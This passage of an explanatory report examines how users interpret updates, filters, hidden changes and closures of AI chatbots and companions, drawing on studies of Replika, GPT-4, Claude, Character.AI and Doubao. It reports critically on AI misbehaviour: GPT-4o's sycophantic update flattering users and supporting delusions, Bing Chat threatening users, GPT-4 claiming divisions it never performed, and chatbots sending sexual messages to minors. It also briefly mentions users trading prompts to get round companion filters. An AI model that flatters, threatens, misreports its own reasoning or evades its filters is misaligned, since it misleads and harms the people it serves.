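| | Companion understands language better | 21 |
| | Companion can love hundreds of other users at once | 40 |

Whether the companion turned cold had a very large effect, explaining about 61% of the variation in mourning in the first experiment. Among people whose companion turned cold, those with a lifetime subscription scored 0.56 standard deviations higher on mourning. The researchers conclude that people mourn more when they have invested more. However, subscribers also scored higher when nothing had changed, so the evidence that investment increased the effect of the change was borderline.

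The option to return to the old version reduced mourning by 0.44 standard deviations but didn't eliminate it. When nothing had changed, the same option slightly increased mourning, and the researchers suggest that it made people suspect a hidden difference. If they are right, a company that offers an old version as reassurance may lead some users to wonder what it changed in the new one.

The third experiment separates change from loss. People who imagined their companion gaining better language skills scored identity discontinuity at 46 out of 100, against 18 when nothing changed, yet they hardly mourned. Those who imagined a companion with hundreds of other lovers scored it at 57, but mourned 0.74 standard deviations more than the language group. People can apparently find a companion quite different without grieving, and seem to grieve when the change makes it seem less caring towards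 them or makes its affection seem less special.

De Freitas and colleagues compare the Replika update to a sudden divorce, and such relationship comparisons are at least as apt as lobotomy. They argue that when a chatbot changes, users feel it is no longer the same one, then mourn it, and finally value the changed version less. Their statistical models support this sequence. But they randomly assigned only whether the chatbot changed. Participants answered the questions about the later steps together, so the order of those steps remains an assumption. Participants were also imagining an update, and people often misjudge how they would feel.

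### Jokes, grief and claims that the chatbot suffers

"They lobotomised her" could mean that the chatbot suffers, that the user suffers, or neither. De Freitas and colleagues measured the user's suffering. They asked about mourning, mental health and well-being, but not whether a Replika could feel anything. Even if a user strongly agrees that they mourned the original Replika, that doesn't prove they think it had a mind, since people also mourn houses and television series.

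Some of the grief was plainly sincere. Survey participants described crying every night, and several said the sudden coldness reminded them of abusive relationships. Other users were clearly joking. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial became an erotic roleplay phenomenon* described eulogies for chatbot partners on the Replika forum, where someone had also posted a parody of the new Replika "Made Safe for Everyone". Software classified 49% of the survey comments as emotionally neutral, 13% as sad and 13% as angry.

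Claims about the chatbot's own suffering are harder to find in this research, though Butterworth's remark about Lily Rose comes close. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about romances with AI, found that some users wondered whether their bots got lonely without them, and a few asked whether they had abused a bot. Such posts suggest that some users took seriously the possibility that a chatbot could suffer, but we can't tell from them how many of those who wrote "lobotomy" did.

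Researchers also disagree about what to call the bond. In a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that the bond is attachment in the psychological sense, partly because users show distress when an update separates them from a companion. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that found personally meaningful bonds but not enough evidence of true attachment or a distinct addiction. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss of Companion Artificial Intelligences* finds no basis yet for treating dependency on a companion as a clinical disorder. A user can be heartbroken without meeting the definition of attachment or of a disorder. The larger analysis by De Freitas's team cannot show that users met either one,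 because it counted words such as "depressed" and did not assess anyone's health.

### Blaming filters and updates

Users of companion chatbots had noticed unwelcome changes before February 2023. Ma, Mei and Su (2023), in *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents*, read 120 randomly chosen posts from the main Replika forum, with 2,917 comments by 462 users. People there spoke of "post-update blues" when a companion seemed unlike itself after an update, and some called their companions lobotomised. The second term implies permanent damage, whereas users who put the change down to "blues" can wait for it to pass.

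Ma and colleagues also found that Replika often forgot users' preferences and sometimes their names. This was a general weakness of the app, so users who looked for damage after an update could easily find problems that existed before it.

Chang and colleagues cover a longer period, from 2017 to 2025. They started with almost 1.4 million Reddit posts and used keywords and text patterns to find 3,292 in which people disclosed their own romantic or sexual relationships with AI. Software sorted these posts into topics, and the researchers grouped them into themes.

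| Main theme of the post | Share of 3,292 posts |
|---|---|
| Technical issues, including changes after updates | 31% |
| Platform governance, including filters and rules | 26% |
| Risky or undesired behaviour by the bot | 20% |
| Users' own behaviour and its consequences | 17% |
| Intimate relationships with bots | 6% |

Over the years, users came to discuss their relationships less and technical problems, rules and consequences more. They often attributed short replies or a loss of romance to a new model or a stricter filter. One asked, "Was the filter reinforced this month?", because a companion that had recently agreed to sex now wouldn't allow a kiss on the neck. Another wrote, "My replika isn't his horny self", describing a company's policy as a change in the companion's character. A few people thought human moderators were altering the bots' replies during chats.

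Most complaints about updates were plainer than this. According to Chang and colleagues, users often described a change as the loss of a feature, and only occasionally used the language of relationships for a technical problem. Complaints about lobotomies are therefore probably among the more dramatic of many mostly ordinary complaints. The table gives each post only one theme, so it doesn't show how many users blamed a filter. Most of the posts (94%) came from five forums, all about Replika or its competitor Character.AI.

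Users' suspicions are often reasonable. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, matched 210,840 reviews of Character.AI to the version of the app available at the time and found that some releases drew stronger criticism than others. This suggests that users were reacting to something in those releases, though a bad review may be about a crash rather than a change in the chatbot's personality.

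But users also report changes when no update has been announced. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, 22% of the discussions about models mentioned a personality that drifted within the same version. One user said that a companion felt "kinda...different" after any time apart. The company might have changed something without announcing it, which tests and company records can sometimes confirm. The difference could also come from chance or from the user's own messages. Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* notes that Replikas tend to adopt their users' slang, humour and even typos, so a companion may behave differently when its user returns in a different mood.

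### The filter as remedy and as injury

Ben Brown criticised Microsoft in 2016 for releasing Tay without even a topic filter. When Replika added one in 2023, its users saw the filter itself as the harm. A person could consistently want a filter on Tay but not on Replika, because Tay posted in public and insulted people who had never chosen to talk to it, whereas Replika's filter interrupted private conversations that adults had paid for.

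Replika's filter put the refusal into the companion's own messages, which probably made things worse. When the companion said "let's change the subject", Luka's rule looked like a rejection by a partner. A good filter on Tay would have been almost invisible, because readers wouldn't have known what it had blocked.

Other Replika users had the opposite complaint. Ma and colleagues found people who received unsolicited sexual messages and could not make the app stop. One said they were 14, and a parent reported a sexual advance while the app was set to friend mode. Like the users who hated the filter, they were complaining about a lack of control. A setting that reliably turned sexual content off would have helped these users without taking it from those who wanted it, although it would not have kept out a child who lied about their age.

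Luka defended the change as a safety measure. In a statement on 12 February, reproduced in the blog post *replika your money or your wife* (2023), Kuyda wrote that the filters were "here to stay" and that the company could not keep users safe while giving them access to "unfiltered models". Her statement probably encouraged the idea of a true Replika under the restrictions, since it confirmed that an unfiltered model existed. Kuyda also told Vice that the company had never positioned Replika as an app for sexual role play, but TheGamer replied that the app's recent adverts had promoted it as one.

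Users had their own safety argument, which was that Luka had protected minors by endangering adults who depended on the app. Moderators of the Replika forum pinned a list of suicide hotlines, and one user feared not surviving the loss of a companion that had helped after a suicide attempt. The argument is stronger against how Luka made the change than against its aim, because Luka could have restricted minors' access and still given adults notice, an explanation and somebody to talk to. Chang and colleagues found that Replika users complained especially often about the difficulty of reaching company staff.

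Microsoft's reasons for limiting Bing Chat were simpler. In long conversations, the chatbot had threatened users and declared its love for them. Microsoft's critics could fairly object that a limit on length also cut off harmless conversations. But they had been using a search engine's experimental chatbot for only ten days when the limit came, and Microsoft had never offered it as a partner.

On 24 March 2023, Luka let anyone who had joined before 1 February restore the old version, including erotic role play. The filters were supposed to be permanent, but they had lasted seven weeks for these users. The reversal weakens Luka's claim that safety required the same filter for everyone, though it does not show that the Italian authority was wrong to worry about minors. In 2025 Italy fined the company €5 million, and Boles reports that the app is still banned there.

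## Complaints of hidden changes, checked against tests and company records

Users who say that a company secretly made its chatbot worse are claiming that something changed, that the change made the chatbot worse, and usually that they know why the company did it. They can be mistaken about the reason even when the chatbot did change.

Nobody knows how often complaints of hidden changes are right, because chatbot users have nothing like Reddit's shadowban check. Researchers have tested a few complaints, and companies have confirmed some faults. The confirmed cases show that users are sometimes right, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because companies don't publish the complaints they investigated and found baseless.

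### Whether GPT-4 declined in 2023

By the summer of 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 model had got worse. A widely viewed post claimed that OpenAI had weakened it to save computing time and money. OpenAI denied this, and some users saw the denial as gaslighting.

That July, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. OpenAI had kept both available to developers, so the researchers could give each the same questions. They asked whether each of 500 numbers, such as 17077, was prime, and prompted the model to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

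Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores 0%, though neither can tell primes from other numbers. If the test also had 500 non-prime numbers, both models would score 50%.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested both versions of GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always answered that they were prime, and the June version almost always answered that they were composite. In one March answer, the model listed every number it needed to divide by and then, without doing any of the divisions, stated that none of them worked. Most of the apparent drop in accuracy was therefore a switch from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "composite". A later version of Chen and colleagues' paper added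 composite numbers and still reported a decline, though a smaller one.

The programming test had a similar weakness. On 50 easy problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. But the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers did not check whether the code worked without them. The marks don't matter to someone reading the answer in a chat window, but they can break a program that runs the code automatically.

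GPT-4 did improve slightly on visual puzzles. It directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, a change some users would call safer and others more restrictive. Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell whether the models were getting better or worse overall.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, or what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, or what it does with a particular prompt. Companies often adjust behaviour through cheap additional training, but the long first stage that creates most capabilities is too expensive to repeat. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the paper gave no evidence of lost capability. In slides from that October, they added that users needed slightly different prompts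 to bring out the capability.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this is not much comfort to someone whose prompts have stopped working. The June version often ignored the request to reason step by step, and the average answer to the questions about prime numbers shrank from 821 characters to 4. Users were right that GPT-4 had changed, and it had probably got worse at some of their tasks. The evidence did not support the theory that OpenAI was cutting costs, and Zaharia confirmed that the paper did not suggest this.

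### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model flattered them excessively. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

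OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in reinforcement learning. These ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that adding the ratings, combined with other changes, weakened the reward that had limited flattery.

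OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's flattery to training the model partly on users' approval, which is close to the suspicion that the model flattered people to keep them engaged. But OpenAI said it had not intended the flattery, and nothing in its account shows otherwise.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of those tests measured flattery. Users may also like flattering replies in a short trial but tire of them, or be harmed by them, over a week. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not actively announced it, so users who complained of an unannounced change were also right.

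### Messages sent to a different model

In September 2025, some people who had selected GPT-4o in ChatGPT got replies from another model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces how OpenAI disclosed this. On 2 September, the company announced a router that could override the user's choice of model and send sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on X that the service might switch models during a chat about "sensitive and emotional topics".

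A user who suspected that another model was answering could therefore have been right. A user who concluded from the same reply that OpenAI had lobotomised GPT-4o would have been right that something had changed but wrong about the cause, because GPT-4o had not written the reply. OpenAI had announced the practice 25 days before Turley's post, but users couldn't tell from the general announcement which of their own messages had gone to another model.

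Wu collected 61,846 posts on X that used the hashtag of the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Of the posts that were clear enough to classify, 7.9% were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and similar interventions. Wu did not count how many people suspected routing before Turley confirmed it, so we can't tell how many guessed correctly and how many adopted the explanation afterwards.

### Six faults in Claude

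Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has explained Claude's faults in unusual detail. Users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on Anthropic's public status page, announced on 12 September that the company had found the causes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained them five days later. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, complained again, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced their complaints to three further changes.

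| Period | What went wrong | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August to mid-September 2025 | Some requests went to servers set up for very long conversations | Poor answers, often several in a row |
| 25 August to 2 September 2025 | A wrong setting made very unlikely words likely | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious errors in code |
| Late August to 12 September 2025 | A software fault sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | A prompt that worked once and then failed |
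| 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning | Less intelligent answers |
| 26 March to 10 April 2026 | A bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices |
| 16 to 20 April 2026 | A new instruction told Claude to keep its replies short | Worse code |

In the 2025 report, Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, evidently in answer to users who suspected that it did. According to the report, all three faults were accidents. The server mix-up at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic shared load among its servers increased that figure, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

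About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one person could get a series of bad answers while a colleague saw nothing wrong. If they posted conflicting accounts online, both accounts could have been accurate.

Users who suspected a deliberate trade-off in 2026 had a better case. Anthropic chose to reduce how much Claude reasoned by default because long pauses had made the program look frozen, and its own tests had shown that this made answers slightly less intelligent but much faster. It explained the change in a message in the program and let users reverse it, though most kept the new setting. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning came from an attempt to make it cheaper to resume an old session. Anthropic stated that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is accurate if "model"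 means the weights, but users who get worse answers because of a new default may not care about the distinction.

In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) judged that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models themselves were not to blame. Users saw very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and which features they used, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). They could hardly have worked out from those symptoms that there were three causes.

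All of this depends on Anthropic's word, because outsiders can't rerun its tests on the servers as they were at the time. But the company did make some embarrassing admissions, including that the instruction to be brief had passed weeks of internal testing, and that it found a 3% drop on one test only when it ran a wider set of tests after the complaints.

### Whether newer models lost their empathy

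When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in early 2026, protesters said its successors were cold and had lost its empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in March by comparing GPT-4o with two newer OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini (the smallest model of the GPT-5 generation).

A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six with an AI companion. Each had ten fixed messages from the user, and the researchers ran each conversation five times with each model, producing 2,100 replies. Software based on a language model rated every reply from 1 to 10 on six scales. The table shows three of the scales.

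| Average rating | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance (p = 0.115). GPT-5-mini, the newer model, was better at noticing danger but more willing to give advice that should come from a professional, and both of these differences were very unlikely to be chance. In one conversation where a 17-year-old discloses self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

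Keeman and Keeman suggest that people missed GPT-4o because its replies varied more and users remembered the outstanding ones. They did not test this on users. The explanation also fits their own data poorly, because o4-mini's empathy ratings varied even more and nobody campaigned to save it. They answer that few people used o4-mini for conversation.

The study is some evidence against a large loss of empathy, as the researchers define it, but it does not show that the protesters were mistaken. People who call a chatbot cold may be thinking of its humour, the length of its replies or its habit of agreeing, which the empathy scale was not designed to measure. All three models also scored close to the maximum, leaving little room for differences to appear. The rating software belongs to the first author's company, and no human experts checked its ratings. The researchers used the models through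 OpenAI's developer service with their own short system prompt, whereas most protesters knew GPT-4o through ChatGPT and compared it with the full-sized GPT-5.

### Reddit posts before and after a release

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, August 2026) examined opinion of chatbots around 35 releases, using 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums written between October 2022 and December 2025. A language model labelled posts as positive, neutral or negative towards the chatbot they mentioned and sorted them by theme. The researchers then compared equal periods before and after each release, 46 days long for OpenAI and 55 for Anthropic.

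| Release | Change in share of negative posts | Change in share of positive posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +10.3 points | −3.5 points |
| GPT-5.1 | −4.3 points | +3.1 points |
| Claude 4 | −10.5 points | +5.3 points |
| Claude 4.1 | +6.4 points | −0.5 points |

After GPT-5 came out, the share of posts describing a perceived decline in performance rose by 9.3 percentage points. Complaints about removed features and forced upgrades also rose, because OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o at the same time. Some users reported specific failures, such as a story critique that invented details, while others mainly objected to losing a model they liked. A post about "decline" could come from either group.

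The share of posts about Claude 4.1 in which users perceived a decline rose by 6.8 points, which Rahimzadeh and colleagues link to a fault that Anthropic acknowledged in late August 2025. One user complained that the company had declared the problem fixed when it was not. The user may well have been right, because Anthropic later reported that other faults had continued into September.

When Claude 4.1 came out, another user had advised people to save screenshots as proof for "when they quietly make it worse in a few weeks". (The researchers lightly paraphrased all the posts they quoted.) Some answers did get worse a few weeks later, which must have looked like confirmation, but Anthropic said the cause was bugs, not a quiet decision.

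The study measures opinion rather than quality, so a rise in complaints does not prove that a model got worse. Other events also happened during the periods compared. For example, Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits around the release of Claude 4.1, and many people complained about the limits.

### How false alarms arise

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so some users will get more bad answers than usual in a given week even if nothing has changed. Suppose a chatbot gives a bad answer 10% of the time, and a million people each ask it 20 unrelated questions in a week. The average user gets two bad answers. But by chance alone, about 43,000 users will get at least five, and the chatbot will seem to them to have become much less reliable.

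If one in a hundred of those 43,000 people posts about it, more than 400 posts will report a decline that never happened. The posts will be sincere, and the people who wrote them will see others reporting the same thing. The roughly 122,000 people who got no bad answers that week will have little reason to post. Prolific users can distort the overall impression further. The 61,846 posts that Wu collected came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each.

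Expectations can rise while the chatbot stays the same. In 2023, people who doubted that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 on purpose mostly thought users were noticing more of its limitations as they used it more. People may also try harder tasks once the easy ones have gone well. Companies raise expectations too. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it demonstrated voice and video features that most users couldn't yet use. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 points, the largest change in any theme in their data. Those users' disappointment did not come from a decline in an existing chatbot.

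Even specialists find it hard to judge a model by feel. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, noted that many programmers still thought Claude 3.7 was worse than the previous version, although its behavioural problems were minor. It said that people can end up trying to convince themselves that a model is good or bad.

Random variation can hide real faults as well as produce false alarms. Anthropic had trouble telling the first complaints of August 2025 from the usual ones. Its routine tests did not detect the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Detailed reports from users later helped Anthropic's engineers find the causes.

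A user who suspects a change can get better evidence by running the same saved prompts several times on different days and comparing the answers without knowing which day each came from. This method could reveal a lasting change but not its cause, and it works only for people who saved answers before they became suspicious. Chen and colleagues could test GPT-4 after the complaints began because OpenAI still offered the March version to developers.

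## How users understand the closure of a companion chatbot

When a companion chatbot service closes, its users lose access to their companions entirely. Replika's users, by contrast, could still talk to a changed companion after Luka added filters, and Luka later let existing users restore the old version. Users of a closed service may decide that their companion has died, has left, or could continue somewhere else, and this belief affects what they do next.

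### The end of Soulmate

Soulmate was an app in which people created AI companions they could text or call. In late September 2023, users learned that the app would close in about a week. Futurism reported that the company behind it had changed owners and was shutting it down, apparently for business reasons.

Jaime Banks, who studies communication between people and machines at Syracuse University, noticed users discussing the closure and saw a chance to study it as it happened. She had ethics approval within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, and asked for volunteers on a forum. *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), her article, draws on 58 users' answers to open-ended questions.

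Banks's title names three ways of understanding the loss: deletion, departure and death. In deletion, a company removes software. In departure, the companion leaves and the relationship ends, much like a breakup. In death, the companion itself ends. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of Banks's participants described the loss as both emotional and technological, and that they often called it a death, either literally or as a metaphor. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users also moved back and forth between the three readings.

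A user known as Mike lost a companion called Anne. "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life," he said, but he also told Banks, "I hope she can come back," which fits a departure better than a death. Banks says the people she talked to knew the chatbot was not a real person and insisted only that their feelings about the connection were real. Someone who called the closure a literal death therefore did not necessarily think the companion was human. They may have meant that something unique, but unlike a person, had stopped existing.

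According to Syracuse University, a few people were merely disappointed, while others were deeply distraught and supported each other in forums. Some posted memorials or commissioned portraits of their companions. Banks's sample probably overrepresents distraught users, because people who didn't mind the closure had little reason to answer a request on a forum in the app's last days. Her participants did describe the closure as it happened, whereas De Freitas and colleagues surveyed Replika users months after the filters arrived. But answers given during the closure can't show how long the grief lasted.

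### What would have to move

Banks's participants often tried to recreate their companions on another platform. Whether this makes sense to a user depends on what they think a companion is. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) applies Banks's ideas to the protest over GPT-4o. It argues that users will see different options when a companion disappears, depending on whether they see it as data, an idea or part of a platform. Some users also treat the companion as a person who can move between platforms.

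| What the user thinks the companion is | What has to survive the closure | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Chat logs, settings and saved memories | Export them and load them into another service |
| An idea | The user's own conception of the character | Describe the character to another chatbot |
| A person | Somebody who exists apart from the app | Help them move, or mourn if they can't |
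| Part of a platform | The original model and service | Campaign to keep it, or accept the loss |

In Reddit posts collected by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, users differ on whether a companion remains the same after a move to another system. One user described the same companion continuing on a new service, writing, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." Another reviewed an entire chat history, with the chatbot's "agreement", to transfer "the essence" of its personality. A third, who had an "AI family" in GPT-4o, concluded that a newer model could have all the same memories but "wouldn't be the same beings".

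Each belief is partly right. Users can often copy a companion's settings and saved notes, but the model's weights and the system prompt normally stay with the company. The copy will therefore have the character's history but may not sound like the original. Technical facts don't settle whether it is the same companion. A user who mainly cares about a name and a shared past may be satisfied with a copy that another user finds unbearable.

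Users who believe their companion is inseparable from the platform have less reason to save their chat logs before it closes. If they change their minds after the company has deleted the logs, it is too late to save them.

### How one study sorted Reddit posts about endings

Poonsiriwong and colleagues examined endings across several services. In January 2026, they collected 830,448 posts from five Reddit forums about chatbots and AI relationships, of which 307,717 still had readable text. Two of the researchers independently labelled a random 500 and then settled their disagreements. They judged that 50 (10%) dealt with "discontinuation". The term covers anything that substantially disrupts an existing connection with a companion, including a closure, an update, or the user's own decision to delete the app.

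A language model then searched the whole collection. On the 500 test posts, it missed 9 of the 50 relevant ones and wrongly included 27 others. It selected 86,551 posts in total, 84% of them from Character.AI's forum. The paper describes these as over 80,000 posts discussing endings, but that figure is probably far too high. If 10% of the whole collection is relevant, as in the sample that people read, the number is nearer 31,000.

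This does little harm to the main findings, because the researchers read about 800 posts themselves and discarded the off-topic ones. They worked in rounds, searched for posts that contradicted their emerging ideas, and stopped when two rounds in a row added nothing new. The method is good for discovering what kinds of explanation exist, but it can't show how common each one is.

Research has found that many users treat the companion and the platform as separate parties. One user wrote of the people running the service, "I am literally watching as they tear my companion apart piece by piece!" Some users also distinguished their companion from the ordinary chatbot underneath, and thought the ordinary chatbot had interrupted when a reply was out of character. This makes the companion very hard to blame, because these users credit it with the kind replies and attribute the cold ones to something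 else.

Users also judged where the change came from and whether it was final. They could attribute it to the platform, to the companion, to both as a single thing, or to their own decision to leave. Their metaphors did not reliably reflect these judgments. One user whose companion had "died" reported partly "reincarnating" her on Google's Gemini, and some who spoke of lobotomy were looking for a way to undo it. Because of this mismatch, the researchers moved from studying the metaphors to studying the beliefs behind them.

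People who named their companion and called it a partner or relative tended to describe heartbreak, while those who referred to it as "it" more often complained about the service. This fits the idea that attachment causes grief, but people may also use more human language because they are upset or because others in the forum do.

### Trapped or changed for good

Suppose an affectionate companion becomes formal after an update, and two of its users explain this differently.

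The first view is that the company's rules are holding the companion back. Users described companions "trapped behind the Safety Layer", or one so "possessed" by an upgrade that she couldn't speak as herself. Believing that the real companion is still there gives users a reason to ask others for prompts that get round the rules, or to reload old conversations. They can take a warm reply as a sign that the rescue is working, and a cold one as a reason to try again. One person kept feeding archived chats to a companion while expecting her to "glitch, and die again", and called this an addiction to a "cyclical sequence of pain".

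The second user thinks the companion has changed for good and can't be rescued, so this user looks back on the relationship and mourns it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who blamed the change on the companion's own will, as in a breakup, rarely discussed ways to reverse it. They seem to have respected the companion's supposed decision but not the company's.

Either user could be right about the formal reply. Filters and routing leave the earlier model intact, while retraining changes it, and users can rarely tell which has happened. After a closure, users have no reply to interpret, and rescuing the companion usually means rebuilding it elsewhere.

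Poonsiriwong and colleagues write that these interpretations "systematically determine" how people respond, but public posts can't establish that. Someone who asks a forum how to restore a companion must already think it possible, while someone who posts a eulogy has usually given up, so the posts don't show the belief separately from the response. The researchers acknowledge part of this problem, noting that requests for help state a belief about finality, whereas in other posts they had to infer it. The response could also shape the belief, if several failed attempts to restore a companion convince a user that the loss is final.

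Users' reactions also seemed to depend on who initiated the ending. People who left by choice wrote less about fixing things and more as if the matter was settled, even when leaving hurt. One set "hard rules", including no replacement character and no "one last message". Another had realised through a companion that they were transgender, and left because they no longer wanted to hide "in a digital space". These users knew what had happened and why, which users of an altered or closed service often don't. But they may also have been readier to leave, and the researchers found few such posts. Letting users trigger the ending themselves might therefore not make an unwanted closure any easier.

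### Character.AI shuts out minors

Character.AI hosts more than 10 million user-created characters. In October 2025, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user and the legal pressure that followed, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for people under 18. It first limited their chat time to two hours a day, then removed their access to open-ended chat on 25 November.

For these users the ban worked like a closure, except that the characters were still there and adults could keep talking to them. It was closer to being locked out than to a deletion or a death. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the service, reports that they could easily sign up with a false age. A minor who gets back in this way loses whatever protections the company reserves for teenagers.

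There is little evidence of what the minors themselves thought. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who consider the ban a much-needed intervention, report that several users received it as "absolute hell". They found very little discussion of safety measures aimed at minors, and suspect that legal and privacy concerns are the reason. A minor who complains under their usual username also risks revealing their age.

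*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) gives more detail on age restrictions in general. The researchers analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as probably written by teenagers, based on clues such as references to school or parents. The posts concern several services, and those about restrictions are not necessarily reactions to the November ban. The researchers paraphrased the posts to protect the writers.

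Some of these users accepted the aim of the restrictions but thought the restrictions went too far. One argued that many teenagers came for comfort and creativity, not mainly for sexual content. Another favoured sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. A third had used an app to manage their mental health and could no longer do so because of their age. Another user objected to the age checks themselves and left a platform after it asked for a face scan.

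One complaint in the same collection supports stricter rules. A user told a chatbot during role-play that they were underage, and it continued using sexual language. The posts make a reasonable case for a working filter rather than a ban on all open-ended chat. They don't show that Character.AI could have built one, or that such a filter would have addressed the emotional dependence that also worried the company's critics.

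### China's rules and the closures at Doubao and Qwen

In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government departments issued rules against services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". The rules took effect on 15 July. ByteDance and Alibaba scrapped the companion features of their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, that same day, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*.

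Both are general-purpose chatbots and continued without the feature, which had let users create "agents", characters with their own backgrounds, personalities and voices. Some modelled their agents on celebrities, game characters, former partners or dead relatives. Doubao alone had over 8 million agents by May 2024.

Qwen closed the feature immediately, while Doubao gave users until 15 October to move their characters to Maoxiang, a sister app, before permanent deletion. Doubao's users also had some warning, because Sina Technology reported on 4 July that the feature would close. But Doubao's and Maoxiang's servers were not connected, and users doubted that the characters who arrived on Maoxiang would be the ones they knew.

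ByteDance sent such characters to Maoxiang, another of its own apps, so it evidently did not think the rules forbade them everywhere. The rules therefore seem to have prompted the closures, but the companies had some choice over how to comply. Sixth Tone does not explain why Maoxiang could keep the characters when Doubao couldn't.

Sixth Tone interviewed four users of Doubao:

- Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate, had talked for up to two years with Scaramouche, a character from the game *Genshin Impact*, at times for more than five hours a day. She saved his voice and her chat logs, then built similar agents elsewhere, but they always fell short.
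- Chen had made an agent of her ex-boyfriend, using recordings of his voice, and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. She moved it to Maoxiang and also paid for a new version on another platform, but neither felt the same.
- Wang, who had few friends at school, had used her agent for guidance late at night. She found life increasingly boring without it.
- Tang had used Doubao to develop characters for stories. She gave up on Maoxiang because it showed advertisements and its AI easily fell out of character.

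Li and Chen both acted as if they could rebuild a companion from records and settings, but found that this did not work. Tang treated the agents as a creative tool and had a similar complaint, so a user can notice that another model plays a character badly without being in love with that character.

Chen's account also gives some support to the regulators. According to Sixth Tone, her chatting became an addiction and made her cling to the past instead of helping her move on. She came to value the agent above her memories of the real man. Yet she grieved when she lost it, and would "be very willing to pay" for its return. At least at first, a rule against emotional dependence will do the most harm to heavily dependent users, the people it has most reason to protect.

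### Whom the Chinese users blamed

Of the four, only Li clearly says who was responsible. "The platform's decision effectively ended our relationship," she told Sixth Tone. She could understand the commercial and regulatory reasons, but objected mainly to how bluntly the company shut the service down, disregarding users' rights and the feelings they had invested.

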